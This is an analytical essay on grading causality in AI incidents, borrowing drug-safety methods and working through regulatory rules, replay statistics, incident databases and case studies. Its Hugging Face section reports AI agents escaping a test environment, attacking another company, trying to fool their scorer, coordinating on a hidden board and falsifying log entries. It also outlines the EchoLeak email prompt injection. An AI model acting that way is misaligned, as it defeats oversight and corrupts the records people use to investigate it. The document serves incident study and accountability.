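New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the 2026 Mondaq article *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The act adopts California's definition of a safety incident but gives companies only 72 hours to report one. An earlier version tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

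### How much suspicion is enough?

Drug rules distinguish between spontaneous reports and cases from organised studies. When a doctor or patient sends a company an unsolicited report, European guidance assumes that they suspect the drug unless they explicitly rule it out. The company must therefore pass on serious cases within 15 days, even if the reporter never says that the drug caused the reaction.

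In a drug study, staff record every illness, whether or not anyone suspects the drug, so the company needs a test for deciding which ones to report. The usual test is whether there is a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused the event. For trials of experimental drugs, the FDA defines "reasonable possibility" to mean that there is evidence to suggest a causal relationship.

| Rule | Causal threshold | Who applies it | Time limit |
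|---|---|---|---|
| Serious spontaneous drug reports in the EU | The reporter's suspicion, which may be implied | The reporter | 15 days |
| FDA trials of experimental drugs | "Reasonable possibility", meaning evidence to suggest a causal link | The company running the trial | 15 days, or seven for unexpected fatal or life-threatening reactions |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Established link or "reasonable likelihood"; suspicion is enough for deaths | The provider | Two to 15 days |
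| General-purpose AI code | Established link or suspicion "with reasonable likelihood" | The company that provides the model | Two to 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Harm "resulting from" or caused by listed events; one category needs no harm | The developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |

"Reasonable likelihood" sounds stricter than "reasonable possibility", though neither has a numerical threshold. EU rules on medical devices require a report if a causal relationship is "reasonably possible", so European lawmakers had the weaker wording available when they drafted the AI Act. A case with two equally good explanations would probably meet the possibility standard, but whether it would meet the likelihood standard is unclear. A cautious company and one reluctant to report could disagree in good faith.

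Who decides may matter more than the wording. Suppose a doctor reports that a patient became severely depressed while taking a new acne drug, and the company's physician blames the patient's recent divorce. Under European drug-safety guidance, the company may add its physician's opinion, but it may not downgrade the case to an unrelated event and leave it out, so the regulator sees both views. The rule exists because a company has an interest in finding other explanations, and because a single reporter's suspicion may seem weak until the regulator receives 20 more like it.

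Article 73 and SB 53 contain no equivalent rule. Suppose a hospital tells the maker of an AI triage system that the system put a man with a heart attack at the back of the queue, and that he died. If the maker concludes that the man would have died anyway, it can argue that its system did not lead to the death, so there was no serious incident to report. The authority would then never see the maker's reasoning and could not compare the case with similar ones at other hospitals.

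Other reporting routes reduce this danger. The AI Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to inform the authorities of serious incidents they identify, so the hospital should report the death even if the maker disagrees. California must provide a way for the public to report critical safety incidents. These routes work best if the people affected know that an AI system was involved. A rejected job applicant, for example, may not know that software ranked her application.

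A no-downgrade rule for AI could require companies to forward any serious case in which a user, clinician or other outsider suspects their system, along with the company's own assessment. This suggestion is based on the drug rules and is not a current requirement. The rule would probably produce many weak reports, because a popular chatbot has far more users than most medicines and people can blame it for almost anything. Regulators could limit the burden by accepting only reports of serious harm with an identifiable person, reporter, system and harm. Dixon and Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology go further and argue for mandatory reporting of all incidents, including near misses. Sidhu and colleagues warn that a wider duty may increase the work for companies and authorities, particularly if someone has to read every report.

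## Can a single AI incident be graded for causality?

Drug assessors learn most about a single case from dechallenge and rechallenge. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) proposes two equivalents for AI systems in healthcare. Reproducibility tests look for the exact conditions under which an error occurs, and ablation studies remove or replace one component at a time to find the one responsible. Embi introduced the term "algorithmovigilance" in 2021 for monitoring the harms of algorithms as regulators monitor those of drugs.

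Suppose a hospital's AI system misses a tumour on a chest scan. An investigator runs the same scan through the same software, and the system misses the tumour again. The investigator then restores the version of the image-processing program from before last month's update, and the system finds the tumour. The update is now the main suspected cause, and the hospital can reverse it and keep the AI system. Balendran and colleagues worry that hospitals may otherwise switch systems off without trying to correct them.

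Removing one component at a time can mislead investigators if several causes work together. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. If a failure needs two changes at once, undoing either one will stop it, so each will look like the whole cause. If either change is enough by itself, undoing only one will make no difference, and neither will look like a cause. Investigators can avoid this by testing every combination, but there are 32 combinations for just five components.

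Both tests depend on a good record of the event. Automatic logs list what the software did but often leave out the clinical setting. A log may show that the system displayed a warning, for example, but not that the nurse was covering two wards and never saw it. Balendran and colleagues therefore want reports to include the software version, the hardware, any connected systems, the order of events and the working conditions.

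They mention the WHO-UMC grades as a method for drugs but don't suggest an AI version. Their tests also examine only the system. When a patient takes a drug again and the rash returns, the harm has recurred, but when an AI system misses the tumour again, only the error has recurred, and the investigator still doesn't know whether the delay in treatment harmed the patient.

Some clinical researchers already plan to grade harms from digital tools. In the protocol for *Remote Monitoring for Rheumatoid Arthritis Flare During Drug Tapering*, investigators assess whether adverse events are related to remote questionnaires and activity monitoring. The grades run from "unrelated" to "definitely", with "not assessable" used when there is too little evidence. They depend mainly on timing and whether something else could explain the event. The table defining them still refers to "trial medication".

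### Possible causes and the records that reveal them

Ezell and colleagues study incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using tools such as web browsers. They sort the possible causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and identify the records an investigator would need for each group.

| Group | What it covers | Example | Most useful records |
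|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training, standing instructions from the developer, and the code that connects the model to users and tools | Training on user feedback rewards flattery | Change logs, system documents, the developer's instructions |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the available information | A customer-service agent cannot reach a customer's order history and gives generic advice | User prompts, web pages the agent read, tool permissions and errors |
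| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly | A coding agent overlooks part of a program and writes a duplicate | Reasoning traces, outputs, actions |

"Cognitive" here describes visible flaws in behaviour, and Ezell and colleagues do not assume that agents think as people do.

Causes in different groups are usually steps in one chain, whereas the suspected causes in a drug case are often competing explanations. In the case of the soldier in Jeddah, the more the antipsychotic contributed to his recovery, the weaker the evidence against cycloserine. By contrast, EchoLeak, a security flaw that researchers found in Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2025, let an attacker make Copilot reveal private information by hiding instructions in an email. The attack needed the malicious email, filters that missed it and a model that followed the instructions, so evidence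 for one of these doesn't weaken the case for the others.

Public information does not show whether Copilot's model mistook the hidden instructions for a user's request or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues say investigators would need the activity logs and the model's reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working through a task. These traces are not conclusive, because they do not always match the process that produced the answer. Developers who penalise a model for writing about cheating can also train it to hide that reasoning.

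The records may not last long either. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI can arrange for the companies to keep nothing. If a harm takes three months to appear, the evidence of what caused it could already be deleted.

### The Naranjo questions for AI

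The table below adapts the ten Naranjo questions to AI incidents. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested it.

| Original question | AI version | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Earlier conclusive reports | Has this version of the system caused this kind of harm before? | Partly, because versions change |
| 2. Event began after the drug | Did the action follow the system's output, and the harm follow the action? | Yes |
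| 3. Improved after stopping | Did the harm ease after the person stopped using the system or the developer corrected it? | Only for continuing harm |
| 4. Returned on rechallenge | Does the behaviour recur on replay? | Partly, because replay tests the system and not the harm |
| 5. Other possible causes | Would the harm probably have happened without the output? | Only if reworded |
| 6. Returned on placebo | Does the behaviour recur without the suspected component? | Yes, and it is easier to test |
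| 7. Toxic concentration in the body | No direct equivalent | No |
| 8. Varied with dose | Did the harm change with hours of use, permissions or computing time? | Partly, because "dose" has several meanings |
| 9. Earlier similar reaction | Had this person been harmed after using a similar system? | Yes, but few reports will include it |
| 10. Objective evidence of the event | Do tests or records confirm the harm? | Yes |

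Question 1 relies on the product staying the same. Cycloserine is still the same molecule that doctors linked to psychosis decades ago, but a developer can change a chatbot overnight and keep its name. An earlier incident is therefore weaker evidence if it involved a different version.

Question 3 doesn't help if the harm happens only once. If an agent sends someone's savings to a fraudster, switching the agent off won't bring the money back. Stopping is more informative when a system keeps causing the same harm, such as rejecting qualified applicants every week. *A WeChat-based, expert knowledge-constrained artificial intelligence health education intervention*, a trial protocol for patients having stomach or bowel surgery, lets investigators suspend parts of the system they suspect of causing harm. If later patients have fewer problems, that would be a kind of dechallenge for the group.

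The original wording of question 5 causes the most trouble. An assessor could count a person's decision to act on a chatbot's advice as another cause. Almost every case would then lose a point, even when the person would never have acted without the advice. The reworded question avoids this because the assessor must judge what would have happened without the output.

Placebo tests are almost impossible in ordinary drug cases, but someone investigating an AI incident can easily run a comparison suited to the question. Removing a user's stored memory tests whether it affected the answer, while putting the same question to a rival chatbot tests whether the first one was unusually dangerous. Even if both chatbots give the same bad advice, the first one's advice may still have harmed the person who followed it.

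The closest substitute for question 7 is a log showing that the system produced the alleged output. The log would confirm exposure, as a blood test does, but would not show that the exposure was enough to cause harm.

Hours of use are also a less reliable measure of dose than milligrams of a drug. If someone's condition worsens as they spend more time with a chatbot, the chatbot may be making them ill, or the illness may be keeping them at home with more time to use it.

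As with drug cases, the separate answers and their evidence would be more useful than a total score.

### What replay can show

Replay means running an AI system again on the recorded inputs of an incident to see whether the behaviour recurs. Unlike rechallenge, replay need not put anyone at risk if the investigator keeps the system away from real accounts and equipment. The investigator can also repeat the test hundreds of times.

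A replay must be repeated because language models normally choose each word partly at random. Lopez and colleagues set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero in their drug-assessment system to make its outputs more consistent. That is sensible for a grading tool, but a replay should use the original temperature, because an answer that appears in 6% of runs at that setting might never appear at zero. If the developer recorded the random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random choices, investigators may also be able to reproduce the original output exactly.

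Suppose that a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 12 of 200 replays. The rate is 6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 10%. The investigator removes the user's stored memory, and the dangerous answer appears in only 2 of 200 runs, or 1%. The formula for prior odds in drug cases also works here:

odds that the answer depended on the memory = (6 − 1) / 1 = 5.

That is a probability of 5/6, or 83%, if the memory never prevents a dangerous answer. The estimate is rough, because the true rate without the memory could easily be 3%, which would reduce the odds to 1 to 1. But the investigator can narrow the range with a few thousand more runs, whereas a drug assessor usually has to rely on existing studies.

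A low rate doesn't clear the system. If an authentic log contains the dangerous answer, the system gave it, even if it would do so only once in 10,000 runs. The rate matters more if the log is missing and the assessor has only the user's word. For illustration, suppose that the chatbot gives the alleged answer 6% of the time, that 90% of people who received it would report it, and that 1% of people who did not would report it by mistake. The odds that a person who reports the answer really received it are

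(0.06 × 0.90) / (0.94 × 0.01) = 5.7,

which is a probability of 85%. If the chatbot gives that answer only once in 1,000 runs, the probability falls to about 8%. If the person asked ten times, the chance of receiving the answer at least once rises, and so does the credibility of the report.

Failing to reproduce the behaviour in replays is only weak evidence against a causal link. By the rule of three, 200 runs without a dangerous answer are still consistent with a rate of up to 1.5%. At that rate, 100,000 people asking the same question could have received up to 1,500 dangerous answers. The Naranjo scale subtracts a point if a reaction does not return when the drug is given again, but a few replays without a dangerous answer wouldn't justify subtracting a point for an AI incident.

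These calculations assume the investigator can recreate the original conditions. Ezell and colleagues say this requires the exact version of the model, its settings and sometimes direct access to the developer's system. If the developer has retired the model, an investigator can test only its successor. If the successor doesn't repeat the behaviour, the developer may simply have fixed the fault.

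A replay can also be misleading if the chatbot has different context than it had during the incident. Its original answer may have drawn on earlier conversations, which a fresh account won't contain. The person's own account may now include conversations from after the incident, including discussions of the incident itself.

A recent drug case had a similar difficulty. *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus* describes a patient whose depression worsened when doctors raised the dose of semaglutide again. About half the drug leaves the body each week, so roughly a quarter of the earlier exposure remained after a two-week break. The case report therefore treats the rechallenge as supportive evidence, not confirmation. Someone investigating an AI incident can avoid leftover exposure by restoring a copy of the account saved just before the incident,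 if one exists.

Long conversations are harder to replay than single questions. A user's second message responds to the chatbot's first answer, so it may not make sense if the replayed answer is different. The investigator can instead supply the original conversation up to a chosen point and replay only the next answer. This shows how likely the system was to give that answer, but not how likely the whole conversation was. Agents are also hard to replay because websites and files change, so Ezell and colleagues want developers to record the state of each tool before, during and after an incident.

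### Grading two links in the chain

Even a perfect replay shows only how the system behaves. In most incidents, someone or something then has to act before anyone suffers harm. An assessor can therefore grade two links separately:

1. From system to action: did the system's output cause a person or machine to act as they did?
2. From action to harm: did that action cause the harm?

If the system could have caused the harm only through that action, then

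P(system caused harm) = P(system caused action) × P(action caused harm, given that the system caused it).

If two links in a causal chain each have a probability of 70%, the whole chain has a probability of only 49%. When the links are graded in words, the chain should therefore get a grade no higher than that of its weaker link, and two "probable" links may justify only a "possible" overall.

Separate grades also show which evidence is missing. Suppose a log proves that a chatbot persuaded a man to start taking a herbal supplement, and he has a heart attack a month later. The link between the chatbot and his decision to take the supplement is strong, but his doctors may never know whether the supplement caused the heart attack. Now suppose a supplement poisons a woman who vaguely remembers reading about it in a chatbot's answer. The link between the supplement and the harm is strong, but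 the link between the chatbot and her decision to take it is weak. An overall grade of "possible" for both cases would hide that the man's case needs medical evidence and the woman's needs a record of the conversation.

Under the definition that Lane and colleagues use, an AI output can be a cause of what a person freely chooses to do. The first link in the chain holds if the person would not have acted in that way, at that time, without the output. The WeChat trial's investigators apply similar reasoning, because the harms they will watch for include delayed medical consultation and inappropriate self-management, which both depend on what patients decide to do with the system's advice.

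Misuse also affects who is responsible for a harm more than what caused it. Suppose a fraudster uses a voice-cloning tool to impersonate a woman and persuade her father to send money. The tool's terms forbid fraud, but the tool may still have been a cause if the father paid only because the voice sounded like his daughter's. If the fraudster had already convinced him by text message, the tool may have made no difference.

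WHO's vaccine classes separate errors in giving a vaccine from reactions to the product. An AI grading scheme could likewise label an incident as misuse, user error or a design fault without lowering its causality grade. Developers would need to know the difference because they can't stop a determined fraudster by improving the AI's answers, or correct bad medical advice by adding identity checks.

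### A man who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger et al., 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hearing and seeing things that weren't there. After he tried to escape, doctors held him involuntarily and gave him risperidone, an antipsychotic.

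As he improved, he told them that he had become worried about the effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and had decided to remove chloride from his diet as a personal experiment. For three months he had used sodium bromide instead, which he bought online after consulting ChatGPT. Too much bromide causes bromism, a poisoning that affects the mind, nerves and skin.

The link from action to harm is very strong. The man's blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range. Over three weeks in hospital, his blood chemistry returned to normal and his psychosis improved. The doctors tapered off the risperidone before he went home, and he was still well two weeks later. His recovery is therefore more informative than that of the soldier, who was still taking an antipsychotic when his symptoms resolved.

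On the Naranjo scale, bromide scores as follows, as an illustration:

| Question | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Earlier reports | Yes, bromism is a well-known condition | +1 |
| 2. Began after exposure | Yes, during three months of use | +2 |
| 3. Improved on stopping | Yes, with treatment | +1 |
| 5. Other possible causes | Open to argument | −1 to +2 |
| 7. Toxic concentration | Yes | +1 |
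| 10. Objective evidence | Yes | +1 |
| Other questions | Not tested or unknown | 0 |
| Total | Probable | 5 to 8 |

The answer to question 5 is debatable because the man also lacked vitamin B12 and folate, and a severe shortage of B12 can cause psychiatric symptoms. Either answer gives a total in the "probable" range. Under the WHO-UMC categories, "certain" is reasonable for the poisoning, because the blood test found bromide at a level that nothing else explains. It is slightly less certain that bromide caused all his psychiatric symptoms.

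The evidence about ChatGPT is much thinner. Eichenberger and colleagues did not have the man's conversation log and say they will never know exactly what he read. From the timing, they think he used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

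This query shows that ChatGPT 3.5 could mention bromide in reply to such a question. It is far from a replay of the original conversation, because the model may have been different, the researchers used their own wording, and they do not report how many times they asked. If they asked once, the 95% confidence interval for how often the answer mentions bromide runs from 2.5% to 100%.

The missing wording matters. According to the case report, the man had read that bromide could replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". If ChatGPT told him to put bromide on his food, its advice was plainly dangerous. If it answered a general chemistry question and mentioned cleaning, the idea of eating bromide was his own. The answer could still have caused him to eat it, but the developer would have a different fault to correct.

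He also seems to have decided on his own to avoid chloride. Without ChatGPT he might have found bromide on a website, picked another substitute or given up. But hardly anyone seasons food with sodium bromide, so he probably got the idea from somewhere, and he named ChatGPT as a source. Eichenberger and colleagues think it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have suggested bromide to someone looking to replace table salt.

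Some assessors would call the first link "probable" based on his account. "Possible" seems fairer, because nobody has checked it and another source could explain his choice. With a complete log, assessors might raise the grade to "probable" or lower it to "unlikely". The overall grade for ChatGPT's role is therefore also "possible", even though the poison is nearly certain.

Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson responded to questions about the case by pointing to the company's service terms. Those terms may affect who is responsible, but they are not evidence of what ChatGPT told the man or whether he would have eaten bromide anyway.

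### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were taking part in internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, and an internal research model was mainly responsible.

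Unlike in the bromism case, investigators had detailed records of what the systems did. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI gave researchers from Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that Hugging Face had already published a technical account with evidence from its own systems. If the unauthorised access is counted as the harm, both links can be graded "certain", because OpenAI's records show what the agents did and Hugging Face's records show the effect.

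Investigators still had to work out why it happened. Press accounts had described an attempt to steal the test answers, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR first worked with about 285 transcripts and substantially revised its report after OpenAI supplied a broader set. A partial log can therefore be enough to grade causality firmly and still lead investigators to the wrong explanation.

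The causes fit all three groups that Ezell and colleagues describe. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, which is a system factor. Some test tasks were impossible, which is a contextual factor. The agents also joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task, which looks like a failure of decision-making rather than understanding.

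Forlini reports that the hardest 22% of tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. A task in that group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one outside it. This supports the idea that very hard tasks encouraged the misconduct, but agents with easy tasks may also have finished before they found the board. Replaying the test with solvable tasks could separate these explanations.

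METR could not run that replay with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and about 7% contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, apparently as small experiments. METR found no sign that agents had successfully deleted evidence afterwards but could not rule it out. The researchers had so much text to analyse that they relied on AI agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack.

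OpenAI had logs but did not understand them in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff decided not to stop the test. After Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July.

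### Illustrative grades and the problem of access

The table applies two-link grading to these cases and to three invented ones.

| Case | System to action | Action to harm | Evidence that could change the grades or explain the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bromide poisoning | Possible | Certain | The ChatGPT conversation |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Certain | Certain | Replays of the main model, to explain its behaviour |
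| Death after an AI triage system put a man with a heart attack last | Probable, if staff normally follow its ranking | Possible, because he might have died anyway | Staff accounts, and survival rates by treatment time |
| Savings lost after a man asked a chatbot about an investment | Possible, because he might have invested anyway | Certain | Messages showing when he decided |
| An anonymous post blames an unnamed chatbot for a friend's illness | Unassessable | Unassessable | The friend's identity, the system and medical records |

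Grades like these will often depend on evidence that only the developer holds. A user may have saved a conversation, but usually can't see the developer's instructions to the model, the model's full reasoning or exactly which version was running. Ezell and colleagues point out that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings. If assessors gave a low causality grade whenever the logs were missing, a company could make its safety record look better by withholding them.

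The Hugging Face case shows that outsiders can gain useful access, but on the developer's terms. OpenAI chose which dates METR could investigate and could redact non-public information. METR says that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. It also says that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its editing decisions. OpenAI (2026) separately brought in advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its account of what the models had done. The Next Web adds that European reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the work, so access to similar models may remain voluntary.

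But developers do not hold all the decisive evidence. In the bromism case, a hospital laboratory established the poisoning, and the patient supplied the only account of ChatGPT's role. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They add that companies deploying a system may be unable to monitor all the context users provide. A developer with complete logs may therefore not know anyone was hurt until a patient or doctor reports it.

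The WHO-UMC categories already offer a fair way to treat missing logs. An assessor could mark the first link "conditional" while waiting for them and "unassessable" if they never arrive and the other evidence is too thin to judge. A refusal to share a log is not evidence either way, since a company may be protecting a user's privacy. Incident databases could also publish how many of each developer's cases remain unresolved because the developer did not provide the logs.

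## Can AI incident reports be screened statistically?

Few AI incidents will get an investigation like the one into the Hugging Face intrusion, and the public collections hold thousands of entries. Drug regulators have a similar backlog and use disproportionality analysis to choose which reports to read first. The calculation needs only four counts, so anyone with a copy of an AI incident database could run it. Whether the result would mean anything depends on how the database's editors counted and labelled the incidents.

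### What a two-by-two table would need

The first row of the table requires a clearly defined product. *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025), a study of muscle breakdown, follows a common procedure for drugs by removing duplicate reports and then assigning each remaining report only to its primary suspect drug.

AI products are harder to define than drugs, because one harmful answer involves a company, an application, a model and a particular version of that model. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) by the organisation that deployed the system. Tesla had 39, Facebook 36 and Google 28, while "unknown" came fourth with 23. Google's count could combine incidents involving a search engine with incidents involving a chatbot.

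Even a product's name can be too broad a category. Acclarent had sold its TruDi surgical navigation system for about three years before adding machine learning to it in 2021, according to the news report *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. A row for "TruDi" would combine reports from before and after the change.

The columns need a harm with a fixed definition. The AIID hosts several taxonomies of harms and causes, but Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. They also list as unsolved the question of whether repeated failures of one system count as one incident or many. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects 5,000 applicants, an AI database may record a single incident, whereas 5,000 patients harmed by a drug could each have a report.

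Duplicate reports can also skew the counts, because several news articles often cover the same event. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted 565 articles and other reports about 75 incidents with autonomous vehicles, or 7.5 per incident. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), they found 1,114 reports about 296 incidents, or 3.8 per incident. An analyst who counted reports instead of incidents would therefore give a vehicle incident, on average, about twice the weight of a deepfake incident.

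The last requirement is a sensible comparison group. Drug analysts usually compare reports about a drug with all the other reports in the database, as *A Nonparametric Bayesian Local-Global Model for Enhanced Adverse Event Signal Detection* (2025) explains. An analyst who did this with AI incidents would flag driverless cars for collisions and chatbots for bad advice, because those are the harms each kind of product can cause. Comparing one chatbot with other chatbots would be more useful.

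But a narrower comparison leaves fewer incidents to analyze, and AI databases are already small. The FDA's drug database had more than 29 million reports by 2024, while the AIID's numbering had reached 1618 by July 2026. The muscle-breakdown study flagged a drug only if it had more than 100 reports of the reaction. Under that rule, hardly any AI product could be flagged for a specific harm.

Publicity would also distort the table. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, notes that governments do not require reports of chatbot incidents and that most people have never heard of the databases that collect them. A chatbot that journalists often write about could look worse than a rival that harms the same share of its users.

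### Reports on AI medical devices

Searches of preprints, open-access medical papers and the wider web found no disproportionality analysis of AI incidents or AI medical devices. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) proposes a framework with a related aim, identifying systemic harms from individual reports.

Medical devices seem the easiest place to start. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA, which publishes the reports in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) covers 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 on devices that use AI. Malfunctions made up 90.9% of them, compared with 77.1% of reports on other devices. That is a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of 1.18, but it compares types of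 report, not particular harms.

Their counts also allow a small disproportionality analysis of one product, the Dario blood glucose monitor, which works with a phone app. It had 275 reports, of which 42 were of injuries. The result, which is only an illustration, depends on the comparison group:

| Comparison group | Injury share, Dario | Injury share, comparison group | PRR | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
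| All other AI devices | 42 of 275 (15.3%) | 42 of 668 (6.3%) | 2.4 | Yes |
| The same, without one laboratory system | 42 of 275 (15.3%) | 39 of 349 (11.2%) | 1.4 | No |

The laboratory system, which identifies bacteria and other microbes, had 319 reports. Nearly all were of malfunctions in which it named the wrong microbe, and only three were of injuries. Those reports lower the injury share of the comparison group and make the glucose monitor look unusual. With so few products in the data, one manufacturer's reports can determine whether another's product is flagged.

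The reports are very concentrated, and most devices have none. In Babic and colleagues' table, the four largest product categories contain only 82% of the reports, which contradicts their statement that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 AI devices and found MAUDE reports for only 52.

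Ren and colleagues instead used the reports to look for factors associated with recalls. Manufacturers had recalled eight of the 16 devices that appeared both in MAUDE and in safety notices from European regulators' websites, and 22 (2.7%) of the 826 devices that appeared in neither. This does not show that reports can predict recalls, since a safety notice announces a corrective action and may result from the same decision as the recall.

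A report about an AI device may also have nothing to do with its AI. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports. The AI may have contributed to the reported problem in 108 of them (25%), and another 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell. A statistical flag based on all 429 could easily reflect problems unrelated to the AI, such as a broken cable or a faulty battery.

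Many of the fields that might settle the question are empty. Babic and colleagues found that 32% of the reports on AI devices had no event date, compared with 22% for devices in general. None gave the location of the event. Both reports classed as deaths concerned people who had used the glucose monitor, and the text of each either said the death was unrelated to the monitor or gave no sign that the monitor was involved.

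### How accurate are automated labels?

Language models could label thousands of incidents quickly, but small error rates can do a lot of damage to a disproportionality analysis. Suppose that 4% of one chatbot's incidents involve a particular harm, compared with 1% of other chatbots' incidents, so the true PRR is 4. A model finds 90% of the real cases and wrongly adds the label to 5% of the other incidents. The measured shares are then

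0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 8.4% and 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 5.9%.

The measured PRR falls to 1.4, and the pair no longer meets the usual threshold of 2. Most of the labelled cases are now errors, because the harm is rare and the model can wrongly add the label to any of the many reports without it. If the model made these errors more often for one chatbot than for the others, they could also create a flag where there was no real difference.

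The accuracy of AI incident labels has been tested on very little data. MIT's test, for example, used only ten incidents. Even if a model labelled all ten correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, by the same calculation that gives the rule of three.

People can label reports consistently if the documents are clear and the categories are fixed. In a study by Ren and colleagues, two researchers separately classified 179 device safety notices using an international list of device problems, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.80. Manufacturers write those notices to explain a known fault, so the notices are probably easier to classify than news stories about AI.

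Manufacturers' labels are less trustworthy as a standard for training or testing models. *MADE* (2026), a benchmark for automatic labelling of device reports, warns that some of its labels come from manufacturers with a possible interest in the outcome. Only one person seems to have labelled each report, so nobody knows how often a second person would agree. MedTech Dive describes a review of 1,000 device reports that software had picked out as likely patient deaths, of which 23% were officially labelled as something else, such as injury or malfunction.

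A model can also label an event an incident when the evidence of causation is weak. *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025), an automatically labelled entry in the OECD's incident monitor, cites lawsuits and expert commentary to justify its classification as an incident. A lawsuit shows only that someone alleges harm, which does not meet the OECD's own definition of an incident. The entry also covers several people's crises, so an analyst who counted entries would count them as one.

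### Press reports and official records of driverless cars

Driverless cars are one of the few cases where an AI incident database can be compared with official records. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report each collision to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports with the AIID's autonomous-vehicle incidents, which come mainly from the press. One of the researchers, Sean McGregor, developed the AIID, so the team had no obvious motive to make it look bad.

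Their 75 incidents date from July 2014 to February 2025. The comparison covers January 2019 to February 2025, when the AIID recorded zero to four incidents a month and the DMV recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The paper describes this period as 85 months, but the dates span only 74, so either the dates or the count is wrong.

The two monthly series had a correlation of 0.123, so the press-based count accounts for about 1.5% of the month-to-month variation in official collisions (r² = 0.015). Late reporting does not seem to explain the weak correlation. When Abraham and colleagues shifted the series by up to six months in either direction, the highest correlation was 0.199, and none was statistically significant.

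They then tested whether the AIID could at least show the general state of the problem. Public-health agencies often describe an epidemic in phases when they cannot count cases accurately, and Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for AI harms:

1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded an incident.
2. Rare occurrence: incidents are sporadic.
3. Rapid expansion: incidents increase faster than use of the technology.
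4. Endemic and unmitigated: the rate settles at a high level.
5. Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue at a lower rate and are less severe.
6. Rare and mitigated: controls keep incidents infrequent and minor.

Rules assigned each month to a phase based on the recent trend and how the number of incidents compared with the average. The press-based and official series fell into the same phase in 15.3% of months, while chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Kappa was therefore (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097), or 0.062, which means almost no agreement beyond chance.

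The low figure is partly a result of the test's design. The AIID had no incidents in 54% of the months, which put those months in the first phase, but the official series was never in that phase. The two could therefore have agreed in at most 46% of months. The sources also cover different events. The AIID includes incidents outside California and incidents with Tesla cars under human supervision, while the DMV's reports include minor collisions that no journalist would cover. The comparison shows that press-based counts are a poor substitute for California's collision reports, but even a perfect database of serious incidents worldwide might not match those reports.

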